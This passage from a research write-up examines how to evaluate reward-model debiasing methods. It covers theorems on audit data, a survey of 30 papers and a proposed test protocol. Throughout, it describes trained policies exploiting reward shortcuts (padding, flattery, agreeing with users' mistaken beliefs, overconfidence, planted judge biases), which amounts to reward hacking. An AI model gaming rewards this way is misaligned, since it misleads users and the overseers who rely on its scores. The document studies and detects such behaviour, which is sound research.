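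The definitions also count a change in either direction as a side effect. If a label-free method reduced both padding and flattery, the drop in flattery could therefore count as one, even though these methods are supposed to weaken many shortcuts at once. A better test for them is whether training with the debiased reward moves a shortcut further from its level in the reference model than training with the ordinary reward does.

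### What audit data cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on audit data can distinguish among success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the researchers know the true reward of every response in the data.

Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit data fixed and changes only the reference policy. Suppose that each response has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, and that

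original reward = length + confidence + quality

The correction removes length from the reward, and people care only about quality. In the audit data, length, confidence and quality are independent standard normal variables. They are also standard normal in each reference policy's responses, but there length may be correlated with confidence or quality. At the KL-regularised optimum, removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature by minus its correlation with length, divided by β. The table uses β = 0.5 and gives changes in standard deviations. It follows the proof, except that the correlation between length and confidence is negative instead of positive, so any change in confidence is an increase.

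| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | +1 | +1 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | −2 | +1 | −0.2 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

In the bottom row, the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length had indirectly rewarded quality. In the top row, its longer answers tend to be worse. The developer can't tell from the audit data which kind of policy they will train, and can't tell from output length either, because it falls by two standard deviations in every case.

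The theorem shows that audit scores can fail in this way, but not how often. The scores can still be useful predictors. Liu and colleagues linked higher RM-Bench accuracy to less style bias in trained policies, and the link also held for length bias on AlpacaEval.

The proof also relies on the audit data differing from the reference policy's responses. If the audit responses come from the reference policy and β is known, researchers can weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy gives high probability to responses the reference policy rarely produces.

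Lamparth and colleagues also found that audit scores can mislead in practice when they re-tested a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to different prompts, but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so the pooled figure made the correction look far more successful than it was. With best-of-64, the correction slightly lowered the length-controlled win rate for two reward models, slightly raised it for two and made no clear difference for the fifth.

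### What is enough to tell the outcomes apart

A second theorem is that measuring true quality and every other shortcut on both policies' outputs is enough to identify the outcome. These measurements define the outcomes, so the proof is short. The theorem holds for any pair of policies with known averages, including policies trained with DPO.

Some of the assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Researchers need a measure of true quality and a complete list of shortcuts, separated from features that people value. Length is often both a shortcut and a valued feature, since extra words can be either informative or padding. The theorem also uses averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions. A policy that became overconfident on medical questions and too hesitant on legal ones could have the same average confidence as before.

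Label-free methods are designed on the assumption that nobody has a complete list of shortcuts. Researchers can still train without a list and test with one. If the tested features had no role in designing or tuning the method, they can stand in for shortcuts that nobody anticipated. A good result still covers only the features tested, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming "no substitution within the measured panel" instead of no substitution at all.

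### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to certify success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the surveyors' own re-tests. Another 12 reported that a policy's quality improved but didn't check a stated list of other shortcuts. Several of the 12 reported output length, which was often the shortcut they targeted, and one also reported refusals. The remaining 13 didn't isolate or measure the effect on a policy's quality.

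The 12 include RRM, Crome, and the ensembles from Eisenstein and colleagues, and the 13 include Patterning and the method that uses disagreement between annotators. The missing measurements don't mean these methods failed, and few researchers were measuring such side effects when the papers came out.

According to the survey, Crome's DPO policy had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Its answers were less than 4% shorter, so the improvement is weak evidence that Crome reduced padding. In the best-of-n tests, Crome's selections refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often at every n. That difference is tiny, but a wider set of measurements could detect side effects like it.

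### A test for label-free methods

A fair test needs two reward models trained on the same preference data, one ordinary and one debiased. Researchers use each one separately to optimise two reference policies from different model families. The first theorem shows why one reference policy is not enough. Optimising each policy with both reward models also helps separate the effect of debiasing from the effect of a poor match between reward model and policy.

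Best-of-n takes the least compute, so it is a good place to start. If no two responses tie, its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n for any reward model, which is 1.2 at n = 8 and 3.2 at n = 64. Comparing reward models at the same n therefore matches the strength of optimisation. Increasing n from 4 to 256 shows whether any benefit lasts as selection gets stronger.

The next step is online training with PPO or GRPO. Researchers should save checkpoints throughout and compare policies at equal KL divergence instead of equal numbers of steps. The runs need to be long because policies can take hundreds of steps to exploit a bias. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases that researchers had planted in a judge, and never exploited the other two. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows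 how much of the difference between policies could be noise.

The measure of quality should not depend on the reward model's labels or instructions. Blind human comparisons and tasks with checkable answers are the best options, with a model judge as a supplement. The evaluation should cover more than one task, because a correction can lower accuracy on open questions while leaving it steady on multiple-choice ones, as happened with the length penalty that made a policy's answers more overconfident. Some prompts should need long answers, so that lost content shows up as lower quality.

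The panel of style features should include:

- length, lists, headings and bold text
- stated confidence and hedging
- agreement with a user's mistaken belief
- refusals of harmless requests
- repeated openings and stock phrases

Results for each type of prompt matter as well as the average, as patterning's uneven effects showed.

Finally, researchers need to look for patterns that the panel doesn't cover. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed of planted judge biases and an automated system that searches raw training outputs for reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent given no information about the judge's bias flagged all six runs in which a policy had exploited such a bias. In a debiasing study, the auditor should read outputs from the reference, ordinary and debiased policies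 without being told which policy produced them. Researchers can then check each suspected pattern on new prompts to help rule out false alarms.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the preference data without telling the people who tune the method. The policy should have to learn to produce the planted feature during online training, which the test of RRM with planted phrases did not require.

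The table shows how to read the main results, all relative to the ordinary reward model.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Less padding at equal KL, with quality at least as high and no other shortcut stronger | Supports the method |
| Shorter output after equal steps, but not at equal KL | Weaker optimisation |
| Shorter output and lower quality, with no other shortcut stronger | Overcorrection |
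| Shorter output and no gain in quality, with another shortcut stronger | Bias substitution |
| A benefit with only one of the reference policies | May not carry over to other policies |

The evidence for a method is strongest if the result in the top row holds for both reference policies and the auditor finds no new exploits. A benefit that shrinks steadily as n or KL increases counts against the method, even if some remains at the end of the test, because developers may optimise harder than the researchers did.
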